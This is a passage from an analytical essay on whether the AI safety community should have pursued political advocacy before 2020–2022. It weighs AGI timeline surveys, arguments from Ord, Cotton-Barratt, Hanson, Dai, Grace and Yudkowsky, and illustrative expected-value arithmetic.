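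People could test part of Brockman's argument quickly, which gave it an advantage over the others. Eight months after he told Congress that programs could learn from ordinary text, GPT-2 did so, though it did some tasks badly. A careful observer could then have trusted OpenAI's reasoning about data somewhat more. GPT-2's performance did not confirm a date for AGI, and Brockman had not given one.

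### What people did about early arrival

People knew before 2020 that advanced AI might arrive early, but most people in the field doubted it and had reason to. Open Philanthropy described its own view as "very contentious".

Open Philanthropy and some of MIRI's researchers thought there was a substantial chance that advanced AI would come soon, and they acted on that view without campaigning. Karnofsky wrote that without his 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. MIRI treated earlier dates as a reason to spend less time on broad communications and concentrate on its relationships with existing laboratories, because few new organisations would have time to become important if AGI came soon. It also decided to keep its new exploratory research private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid helping others build AGI faster.

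OpenAI spoke to legislators but asked for little. Brockman recommended that governments measure AI progress and lay the groundwork for international coordination. Two months earlier, Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, had told another House subcommittee that he would concentrate on ethics, jobs, and measuring and forecasting AI. Neither man needed to believe that AGI was far away to ask for so little. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI later that year.

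## Did a mid-century median justify waiting?

The surveys of 2012 to 2019 mostly gave median dates for human-level AI between 2040 and 2070. A median alone could not show whether political action could wait, because that also depended on how likely AI was to arrive much earlier, how much a campaign could have achieved in that case, and how much harm it would have done if AI arrived late. On most of the surveys' figures, an early public campaign made sense only if it would help several times more in the early case than it would harm in the late one. Preparation that took little effort, such as drafting proposals for laws, needed a far smaller benefit to be worthwhile.

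### Forecasters who share a median

Two people in 2016 could both have given HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 but disagreed about the chance by 2030. One who thought breakthroughs were unpredictable might have said 16%, while one who thought progress was steady might have said 2%. The first would have had eight times as much reason to prepare for HLMI in the 2020s, but a survey that reported only medians would have shown no difference between them.

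In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but that the chance of it arriving soon depended on how AI improves. If a single huge advance could produce it at any time, an average wait of two centuries would still mean a 1-in-200 chance every year, which he agreed would be high enough to act on. Over fourteen years, that chance adds up to about 7%. But if AI improves through many small advances, it might take 10% more or less time than expected and would almost certainly not arrive next year.

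Hanson believed AI would progress through small advances. He pointed out that the most cited papers in any field receive only a small share of its citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He conceded that AlphaGo was a jump, but said it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. His case for waiting therefore depended on both the late expected date and his confidence that AI would not come much sooner. The surveys gave little support for that confidence, since their dates for a 10% chance came long before their dates for an even chance.

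Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, considered the probabilities for the next 10 and 20 years more relevant to decisions than the median. In a passage the LessWrong writer Wei Dai quoted in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post drafted in 2017, he put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within 10 years and 35% within 20. Hanson replied that these were "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. Christiano called the arguments on both sides "really quite shaky".

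### Ord on which work to do early

In July 2014, Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, addressed the timing question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which concerns threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, including AI. Ord argued that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn that AI was not the main danger, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulating AI research mattered more. Ord thought specific research done early might easily be worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later.

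Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens, and skills learned early stay useful for longer. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, though Ord warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Some problems also have to be solved in a fixed order, but he was least certain how much this mattered. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most of the specific research for later decades.

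Political work can be either flexible or specific. Ord listed political influence and advocates for the cause among the flexible resources to build early, because they would be useful whatever the final steps turned out to be. A detailed AI law would have been specific work, which he expected to miss its target. His argument therefore supports gaining contacts and expertise in government, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy later paid CSET to do, and counts against lobbying for particular laws in 2014. It doesn't settle whether to campaign publicly, since a campaign recruits advocates but also risks the damage he associated with rapid growth.

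The essay's weakness is its use of dates. Ord took the medians of 2040 and 2050 from Müller and Bostrom's survey and concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. But a median of 2040 puts half the probability before 2040, and the same respondents gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, eight years after he wrote. If AI arrived that soon, recruitment that takes decades to produce results would do little good.

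### Cotton-Barratt on early scenarios

The following year, a colleague of Ord's took up this problem. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. The early scenario was less likely, but few people would have had time to work on safety before AI arrived, so each person's contribution would count for more.

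This depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra year is worth ten times as much in the smaller effort. Cotton-Barratt's first model is

value of work for AI soon ÷ value of work for AI later = (p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)

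where 1 stands for soon and 2 for later. The probability of each scenario is p, the relevance of work done now is n, and the total work the problem will have received by the time AI arrives is r. He collected guesses from researchers at FHI, and their medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these give 3.3. An extra unit of work was thus about three times as valuable when aimed at AI soon, although the researchers considered that scenario less than a quarter as likely.

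His second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, so an early 1% increase in the total remains a 1% increase. An extra unit of work then matters most where the least has been done. The median guess was that three times as much past work had addressed AI arriving later as AI arriving early, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and concluded that both scenarios deserved attention and that the field might be neglecting the early one. But the inputs were very rough. Combining the lowest guesses in the first model gives about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150.

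It is uncertain how far Cotton-Barratt's result applies to politics. For the early scenario, he was thinking mainly of technical research, and his models leave out the possibility that work does harm, as a campaign might. The first few people also add the most value in his models, whereas a campaign may achieve nothing until it is large enough for legislators to notice.

He did see one danger in work on early scenarios that would also apply to a campaign. If the work grew large and the people doing it sounded confident that AI was coming soon, they could look silly when it didn't arrive, and would then find it harder to get attention for the more likely case that AI would arrive late. He thought they could guard against this. He also suspected that fear of looking silly already kept researchers away from early scenarios, because few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably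 seem wasted afterwards.

### What waiting could gain, and what it could lose

A choice that people can postpone until they know more has *option value*. A couple that can choose between the garden and the hall on the morning of the wedding will do better than one that has to choose a month earlier.

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, asked why people shouldn't "mostly wait" and deal with problems in AI systems once they understood them better. He added in the interview with AI Impacts that resources saved now would grow, and compared early work on AI to asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war. The argument is somewhat persuasive for legislation. Someone drafting an AI law in the spring of 2016 would have had AlphaGo in mind and might have written rules for systems that learn by playing against themselves, which could have missed programs that learn by predicting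 text. Hanson also feared that the public would learn to ignore warnings if many people gave them before the danger was acute.

Waiting also avoids mistakes that are hard to undo, since an organisation can campaign later but can't take back a campaign it has already run. The officials who administer a bad law and the companies that profit from it have reason to resist its repeal. If one American party adopts AI safety as its cause and the other turns against it, a better proposal ten years later may lose the votes of half the legislature regardless of its content. Someone in 2016 could only guess how likely either outcome was.

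But delay can be irreversible too. If AI comes early, nobody can recover the lost years, and the companies that a law would regulate may have become rich enough to block it. Waiting also has option value only if a warning comes in time, as Hanson accepted. He made an exception for "foom", a scenario in which one small team's AI improves itself so fast that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours or months. If that could happen soon, people would have to act beforehand, but Hanson thought it unlikely. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 gave a median estimate of a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of reaching HLMI. That is a broader event than foom, since many systems could improve at once.

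Dai replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* that early work could be urgent even without foom, because people had to ask which warning sign would leave enough time. He thought safe AI might depend on philosophical problems that would take a century to solve, in which case a clear warning ten years ahead would come too late. He also doubted that saved resources would grow, because the field lacked qualified people more than money. Keeping a researcher out of it today doesn't produce more researchers later. Much the same applies to politics, where a foundation can invest its money until 2030 but can't then hire people with ten years' experience of AI policy unless they started by 2020.

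Dai admitted that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within a few decades. Hanson did not change his position as language models improved. He was still asking the question in June 2022 in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, where he complained that it seemed years since anyone in the debate had engaged with him.

### A worked example

The calculation in this section is new arithmetic on published survey dates, and none of the survey teams made it. Their headline results give the dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of human-level AI. Finding the chance for other years requires a curve through those two points. One simple choice is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last before they fail:

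P(t) = 1 − exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ)

Here P(t) is the chance that AI arrives within t years, λ sets the timescale, and k determines whether the yearly chance stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). For the 2016 question about HLMI, the points are 10% at 9 years and 50% at 45 years, which give k = 1.17 and λ = 61.5. The year 2030 was 14 years away, so the fitted chance of HLMI by then was 1 − exp(−(14 ÷ 61.5)¹·¹⁷), or about 16%.

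Suppose early advocacy gains G if AI arrives by the chosen date and loses L if it arrives later. If p is the chance that AI arrives by then, advocacy is worthwhile on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when G ÷ L is greater than (1 − p) ÷ p.

| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | G ÷ L must exceed | Chance by 2040 | G ÷ L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 27% | 3 | 50% | 1 |
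| Grace and colleagues, 2016, HLMI | 16% | 5 | 28% | 2.5 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, full automation | 7% | 13 | 12% | 7 |

The second date matters because someone in 2016 had no special reason to choose 2030, though it seems a natural choice to anyone who has seen ChatGPT. The later date makes campaigning look better, but G, the average gain, then also covers later arrivals and should be smaller. A campaign in 2016 would probably have done less good for AI that arrived in 2039 than for AI that arrived in 2025.

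Both G and L can include human extinction, so a ratio of five may not be easy to reach. Suppose a campaign in 2016 would have cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point if AI came by 2030, but raised it by a tenth of a point if AI came later, because politicians had stopped listening. The ratio would be ten, which is enough to justify the campaign on the HLMI forecast but not on the full-automation forecast. If the later harm were three tenths of a point, the ratio would be 3.3, which is too low on both forecasts. Nobody in 2016 could estimate such effects to a tenth of a percentage point.

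The method of combining forecasts matters as much as the wording of the question. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same answers about HLMI by fitting a curve to each person's forecast and taking the median of the curves' parameters, which gives extreme answers less influence. They got a 7% chance of HLMI by 2030 and 22% by 2040, so the ratio would have to exceed 13 for 2030 or 3.5 for 2040. Their 2019 survey of researchers gave 5% and 18%, which would require ratios above 19 and 4.5.

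Individual forecasts differ even more. The required ratio is at most nine under Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10% by 2036, and about two under Christiano's estimate of 35% within twenty years. AI Impacts reported a 0.01% chance of full automation within twenty years, and anyone who believed that figure would have needed a ratio of about 10,000.

### What the model leaves out

Campaigns take time to produce laws. If a campaign begun in 2016 needed five years to have any effect, it couldn't have helped with AI that arrived before 2021. The HLMI curve gives a 5% chance of arrival that early, which leaves 11% for the years when the campaign could help. If the campaign does neither good nor harm when AI arrives too early for it to help, the required ratio rises from five to between seven and eight. But lead times are also a reason to start early. Someone who wants a law in force by 2030 and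 expects it to take ten years has to start by 2020 rather than wait for better evidence.

The model also compares campaigning now only with never campaigning, but people could instead wait for a warning. Suppose half of the early scenarios give a warning, and a campaign begun then achieves half as much as one begun now. Waiting then captures a quarter of G on average and, if there are no false alarms, avoids L entirely. Campaigning now is better than waiting only if G is more than about seven times L. If waiting captured four fifths of G, G would have to be more than about 26 times L. The dispute between Hanson and Dai about warnings could therefore matter more than the difference between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts.

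Both calculations assume that campaigning helps if AI comes early and does harm if AI comes late. Either assumption could be wrong. A rushed law in 2018 might have made an early arrival more dangerous, and public support won in 2016 might have lasted for decades.

The community also didn't have to choose a single strategy. Cotton-Barratt suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI. A few organisations could have campaigned while the others advised officials quietly, and everyone could have learned from the reaction. Dividing efforts this way is harder in politics than in research, because officials annoyed by campaigners may not distinguish them from the quiet advisers. Even a small campaign could therefore have damaged the advisers' standing with officials.

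### Preparing costs less than campaigning

Some political work involves little publicity. A small team could draft *policy asks* (specific measures advocates request from a government), find out which agency or committee had the power to adopt each one, and agree in advance on which developments would justify going public. If AI came late, the main loss would be the team's salaries.

Suppose a campaign loses 100 units of value if AI arrives after 2030, while drafting uses up 2 units whenever AI arrives. The HLMI forecast gives a 16% chance of AI by 2030, so to be worthwhile, the campaign must gain more than 525 units if AI comes early, and drafting must gain more than 12.5. Even if Ord was right that specific work done too soon loses nine tenths of its value, drafting would still be worthwhile if the same drafts, written at the right time, would be worth more than 125 units.

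Preparation also makes waiting safer, because people who already have drafts can respond to a warning sooner. If a prompt campaign would gain 500 units, and preparation raises what a late campaign gains from half of that to three quarters, then preparation adds 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 500, or 10 units, and takes 2. These numbers are illustrative, but drafting would have to take several times as much to reverse the result.

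Such a team would have been much easier to afford in 2019 than in 2014. Three people might have cost $500,000 a year, which is more than a quarter of what MIRI and FHI had between them in 2014 but little more than 1% of the field's estimated spending in 2019.

Drafts can go out of date, and good ones can sometimes be written quickly. The researchers who studied Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 helped draft a bill the same year. But they could draw on decades of nuclear weapons research, whereas AI policy had few experts of any kind before CSET opened.

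Even Hanson told Dai that a few people should work on any problem that will eventually matter, so that someone is ready to warn the rest when it gets close. Open Philanthropy went well beyond this by funding research and training. It had no settled policy goals in 2020, which was a good reason not to lobby but a weaker reason not to draft proposals, since a small team could have written several conflicting ones without committing anyone to them.

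## What other reasons were given for staying out of politics?

Members of the AI safety community also gave reasons for restraint that would have applied even if AGI was near. They said that nobody knew which policies would help, that publicity could bring bad laws or speed up a race, that the field was too small, and that governments and the public would respond badly or too late. Nearly all of these were reasons not to campaign or lobby for particular laws, but few were reasons not to work out what to ask for, and some were reasons to start sooner.

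Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the fullest list of objections to one kind of political action, slowing AI development. She published it on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but she had been discussing the subject with people for months. She wanted to know why people who feared that AI might cause human extinction so rarely considered this option. She wrote only about her own part of the community and acknowledged that people in Washington might think differently. Her list is therefore good evidence that people held these views, but not of how many did.

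### Nobody knew which policies would help

In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's programme on AI strategy, wrote in a personal post that most work on AI policy would have to wait. He didn't know whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. A wrong answer could be hard to correct, because legislators rarely reverse a law they have just been persuaded to pass. Flynn described a wide consensus in the community against proposing concrete policies too early. MIRI linked to his post in its newsletter the following month.

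Flynn was unsure even about policies that most people consider obviously good or bad. He had heard thoughtful people tentatively argue that antitrust law and government regulation might make things worse, while invasive surveillance and weaker computer security might make them better. For instance, a few dominant companies might find it easier to agree on safety rules than many small competitors.

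Three years later, Muehlhauser gave much the same reason for Open Philanthropy's caution. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" because nobody could say whether the effect would be positive or negative.

The first grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. The second has the same chance of producing 100 units, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. The second grant is worth half as much as the first, even though it is twice as likely to do good as harm.

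By the same numbers, research on policy was also worth paying for. If a study could reveal in advance whether the second grant would do harm, the foundation could make the grant only when it was safe. That would raise the grant's expected value from 20 units back to 40, so the study would be worth 20 units, as much as the grant without it. Real studies are rarely so conclusive, but uncertainty about whether a grant would do harm is a reason to spend less on lobbying and more on studying which policies to support.

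In 2017 this was a strong reason not to lobby for detailed regulation of AGI, because the people who had thought about it most couldn't agree on what would help. No quick test could have settled the long-run effects of a law, but a small team could have drafted several proposals at little expense and asked officials and lawyers to find faults in them.

### Were the missing proposals a reason or a result?

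Flynn did recommend some policies. He thought governments should fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added that they should also pay for joint research projects, based in fairly neutral countries and open to any state that wanted to join. One reader of his draft thought even this short list might be controversial.

The first of these is an ordinary policy ask, since a legislature can fund research without knowing when AGI will arrive. The 2015 open letter called for the same research but didn't ask governments to pay for it. So the lack of a good policy ask explains why the community didn't lobby for rules on AI development, but not why its leading organisations apparently made so little effort to get public money for safety.

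For other policies, the order in which the community planned its work helped keep the list short. Flynn expected a few unusually gifted researchers to clarify the big strategic questions first. Others would then study narrower questions and make recommendations, which many people would put into practice. Jade Leung, who commented on his draft, noticed that this plan had no obvious place for the stage at which people write policy asks, when they compare the policies that could carry out a strategy before anyone tries to implement them.

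Advice to newcomers had a similar effect. An undated career guide, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, recommended spending the first few years learning, doing research and meeting people rather than pushing for a specific proposal. It warned about the *unilateralist's curse*. If ten people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if the other nine are right to hold back. This is a good reason to consult others before lobbying, but one way to do that is to publish a draft proposal for criticism.

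Some people disputed the consensus when Flynn described it. In *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*, klevanoff accepted most of Flynn's post but doubted that waiting would bring much more certainty. klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of Washington, reported that think tanks there were already hiring people to work on AI. If the safety community offered no proposals, klevanoff argued, people who cared less about safety would offer theirs and gain the influence. Publishing ideas would also let critics improve them, and early mistakes would probably do less damage than late ones. klevanoff wanted the community to decide how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, but did not call for immediate action.

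Another reader doubted that thought alone could answer the strategic questions. If ten clever outsiders tried to work out from first principles how the medical establishment behaves, someone with years of experience in it could refute them within minutes. On this view, the community couldn't have a sound strategy until it had people who had worked in government, whereas Flynn expected to need most of them after the strategy was worked out.

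Open Philanthropy was funding some of the missing research. Muehlhauser listed 22 grants from 2016 to 2020 that he judged to be almost entirely for AI governance, and one of their purposes was to learn which goals were worth pursuing. But 14 of the 22 were made in 2020, which suggests that the foundation had only recently begun to support many different groups. Its spending did not necessarily follow the same pattern, since the earlier eight grants included the $55 million for CSET.

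The lack of policy proposals was both a reason for restraint and a result of it. Berger and Oehlsen recall that there were few obvious things to do when Open Philanthropy began working on AI. Nobody could have lobbied responsibly for a detailed law at that point. But people who wait until they are confident to write proposals get no criticism from the officials who would have to carry them out, so they stay uncertain for longer. The lack of proposals therefore became a weaker excuse with each year that people didn't draft any.

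### Bad laws and party politics

Another worry was that publicity could lead to premature regulation even when nobody was asking for a law. In a May 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which could make premature or harmful regulation more likely. He believed that these efforts had already led to such coverage to some degree, but the effect on regulation was a prediction.

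How much this should have worried someone depended on what they expected from AI. Karnofsky thought its effects would mostly be good, and he had the rough impression that a global catastrophe from an AI accident was not very likely overall. On that view, a law that delayed medical or scientific progress would do real harm. In an August 2022 essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander pointed out that European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone would have found these examples encouraging, though Karnofsky would have seen them as a warning.

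When people objected that regulators didn't understand advanced AI, Grace similarly replied that regulators need to understand a technology to steer it well, but can slow it down by accident, and often do. This answers the objection only for people who want AI in general to slow down. It doesn't address Muehlhauser's worry that the rules would mostly slow the more careful countries.

People could have examined this fear without much effort by studying what happened to other technologies. Grace listed several that societies had slowed out of caution, including human cloning, geoengineering and fracking. Some of her cases support Karnofsky. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A more systematic study in 2016 could have shown how often public alarm leads to bad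 rules and how long those rules last.

The fear that AI safety would become a partisan issue is less well documented. Brundage came close to expressing it in his comments on Flynn's draft, where he worried that launching large international projects could "politicize the issue more than might be optimal" while governments were still working out the details. He was objecting to one proposal, and he suggested that governments instead give money or computing hardware to developers that opened themselves to inspection. So at least one person who worried about politicising AI had a policy to propose. Asking Republicans and Democrats to react to different descriptions of the risk would have been an inexpensive way to find out how easily the parties would divide over it.

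### Would slowing down lose a race?

Several people feared that political action would start a race between countries or help the wrong side win. Flynn thought an arms race would be much easier to start than to stop. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, still listed the need for a treaty to prevent one as an open question. By 2022, according to Grace, Alexander was raising the objection that a campaign by the safety community would mainly slow American companies, especially the most careful ones, and let reckless developers finish first.

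Grace used a simple game to argue that this situation might not be an arms race. Two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit building AI. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both lose 10 units. If only one builds and nothing is destroyed, the builder takes 10 units from the other. Player A's average results are as follows.

| | B doesn't build | B builds |
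|---|---|---|
| A doesn't build | 0 | −10 |
| A builds | −1 | −6 |

Player A should build if B builds, because −6 is better than −10, and hold back if B holds back. Both do best if each can trust the other to stop, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where each side is better off building no matter what the other does.

The result depends on the chance of destruction, *d*. If B holds back, building gives A an average of 9 − 20*d*, which is positive only when *d* is below 45%. If B builds, A should build too unless *d* is above 90%. Grace chose the numbers for illustration and noted that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If destruction costs 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when *d* is below about 8%. According to Grace, the median AI researcher surveyed put the risk of extinction at 5% to 10%, so even in this toy model it is unclear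 whether the players are in an arms race.

Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, one side spends nothing on safety, and AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom. She thought most people would say that the other side should race too. But if half the benefit of that side's safety work also reaches its opponent, its best choice in the model is to work entirely on safety and give up any chance of finishing first.

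Neither model shows what the United States or China would do, and Grace warned that her models probably weren't very good. But both show that the argument from races depended on guesses that people could have written down and compared in an afternoon. Even if the argument was correct, it counted only against one country slowing down alone. It was a reason to seek agreements between countries and had no bearing on whether governments should fund safety research.

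### A small field with friends in the companies

In 2017 the community would have struggled to run a serious campaign. FHI alone was trying to fill four administrative posts within a few months, and Flynn reported similar shortages elsewhere. Few people had government experience, and Wiblin published his interview partly to recruit some.

This supports starting small, but not staying out of politics indefinitely, because a field can hire people with the skills it lacks. Flynn thought a large number of people might have to act together within a short period, so he urged readers to prepare for careers in government, lobbying and party politics. Grace added that the community didn't have to do everything itself, because many other people also had an interest in survival and some of them already knew how to campaign.

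The community also had close ties to the companies it would be campaigning against. Two of the largest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander compared this to a world in which Greenpeace and Exxon belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quoted, expected an attempt to slow AI through regulation to fail because voters and politicians like science and jobs. He thought the attempt would also make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies or cranks. Grace also cited a worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading laboratories.

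These fears were plausible. Company founders signed a letter in 2015 that didn't ask them to give anything up, but they might not have signed one that called for limits on their work. Grace replied that many AI researchers were worried themselves and didn't want to destroy the world. She also objected to calling a campaign for caution a "defection" against friends. She thought people who meant that the companies might retaliate should say so, because that is a practical risk and not a moral objection.

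Adding one or two questions to the 2016 survey would have taken very little effort and provided better evidence than anyone had of how researchers would react to a proposal for regulation. The risk of angering companies came mainly from public confrontation, so it was no reason to avoid advising officials quietly.

### Would AI arrive too suddenly for governments to respond?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that AI might go from roughly human ability to something far more intelligent very quickly. Someone who believed this could conclude that governments would act too slowly to make a difference. But documents from the time that discuss sudden progress usually draw a different conclusion. In its early report on AI risk, for example, GiveWell warned that rapid progress could leave society unprepared, and treated this as a reason to prepare.

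If AI advances too fast for governments to respond, political work has to happen before then. Sudden progress is a reason to give up on politics only if laws passed in advance would also fail, for example because a secret project could ignore them. Hanson and others argued about how abrupt the change would be, but no easy experiment would have settled the question.

Karnofsky, who held back from publicity, expected that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of its benefits and dangers and would work to manage them. If so, nobody needed to alert the public in 2016, because people would become aware later as the technology advanced. He stated this expectation in a single sentence of his May 2016 post. The following year, Yudkowsky argued at length that it was wrong.

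### Yudkowsky on fire alarms

Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017, and MIRI excerpted it in the newsletter that linked to Flynn's post. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley filled a room with smoke while students completed questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all saw calm faces and did nothing.

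A fire alarm ends this deadlock because everyone hears it at the same moment and knows they can leave without looking foolish. Smoke coming under a door doesn't have this effect, although it is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky thought there would be plenty of signs that AGI was coming but no equivalent of the alarm, because people would always be able to dispute what the signs meant until somebody had built it.

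He gave several reasons. Even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools, but those tools can improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that in 2017 one student could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years before. People can also explain away each success. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned a little about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

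At one conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known researchers agree that AGI was a long way off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80% or 90% on puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, where the best result was then 50% to 60%. Within months, a new system reached about 70%. Yudkowsky inferred from the silence that the panel had no real model of progress to support its talk of decades. But the forecast about pronouns seems to have been right, because GPT-2 set a record on such puzzles in early 2019 with only 71%.

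Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to postpone technical work on AI safety, and he said little about laws or campaigns. His argument still applies to people who planned to campaign once experts agreed that AGI was near. If experts never agreed, they would never campaign. Without such agreement, he wrote, the choice was to "either act despite that, or not act". He borrowed a comparison from Stuart Russell, in which astronomers discover that aliens will land in thirty years. People would start preparing at once, or at least write a schedule of what they would do and when, so someone who says "later" without a schedule is procrastinating.

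He suggested that people who insisted on waiting spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety plan they could, then publish it, however inadequate. Anyone who had done the same with legislation from 2017 on would have had ten drafts by the end of 2022.

But Yudkowsky gave advocates little hope. He thought that institutions which ignored a danger thirty years away were making many mistakes at once, and that a warning wouldn't suddenly correct them all. He expected that any public panic would arise by coincidence, perhaps because of a film, and would focus on fairly trivial dangers. Of the writing from these years, this most clearly expresses the doubt that the public would respond in time. It counts against both relying on a late surge of concern and expecting much from an early campaign.

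His historical examples were less persuasive than the experiment. He chose two inventions that arrived sooner than their inventors expected, but driverless cars were already arriving later than predicted. He admitted that people had also said "fifty years" when an invention really was fifty years away, and claimed only that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. His pessimism about the public also fits poorly with his statement in the same essay that Bostrom's book, Elon Musk's tweets and Russell's support had made it more acceptable to talk about the danger. The students in the smoky room stayed seated because nobody else stood up, so a few respected people reacting in public might have partly served as an alarm.

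### Was it hopeless to persuade people or to slow AI down?

People also told Grace that they couldn't persuade the public when they couldn't even persuade professors. She doubted this. She had talked about AI risk with taxi drivers and strangers for years without difficulty, and a make-up artist had once given her a long speech about the dangers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had won over many readers, including her, although as far as she knew neither had written a compelling, accessible case that took less than two hours to read. Her conversations are only anecdotes, and some of the people may have been agreeing out of politeness. A poll could have tested the question properly, and Grace mentioned a representative British survey in which most of the common visions of AI caused more concern than excitement.

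Others told Grace that delaying AI was pointless because the delay would be short. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that if the most careful companies held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace thought even a year was valuable, since safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020. She also thought delays could last much longer. She had the impression that countries with different cultures had often become cautious about the same technologies, and she thought similar local rules or social disapproval could slow AI without a worldwide agreement.

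Grace's list includes some objections that contradict each other. Some people feared that a delay would be too short to matter, while others feared that a pause would never end and humanity would miss out on space travel. She also suspected that people had motives they were less willing to defend, such as hoping that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, finding the research fascinating, or disliking conflict. She had no measure of how common these motives were.

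Grace's main complaint was that the community applied a double standard. Its members had spent some fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence, working harder when someone pointed out an obstacle, but they dropped the idea of slowing AI down when someone pointed out an obstacle to that. Grace was not sure that any particular attempt to slow AI would be wise, though she tentatively guessed that it would. She was much more confident that people had rejected the general idea without giving it as much thought as they gave technical problems.

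## Should the strategy have changed between 2020 and 2022?

Before 2020 the AI safety community could defend its political restraint by saying that AGI was probably decades away, nobody had a good law to propose, and the field had too few people to campaign for one. These defences had all weakened by the end of 2021 and weakened further by August 2022. Language models were improving quickly and fairly predictably as they grew. That was reason enough to prepare for a public debate before ChatGPT started one, even though the new evidence didn't show that AGI was close and surveyed AI researchers hardly changed their forecasts.

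### The scaling laws of January 2020

The GPT-2 paper had compared four models, the largest 13 times the size of the smallest. A year later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues compared models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The researchers measured each model's *loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. A loss of 3 is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.5 to choosing among four or five.

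When a model had enough data and training, its loss depended on its size in a simple way:

L(N) = (K ÷ N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Similar laws held for the amount of training text and for computing power. The shape of the network, such as how many layers it had, made little difference.

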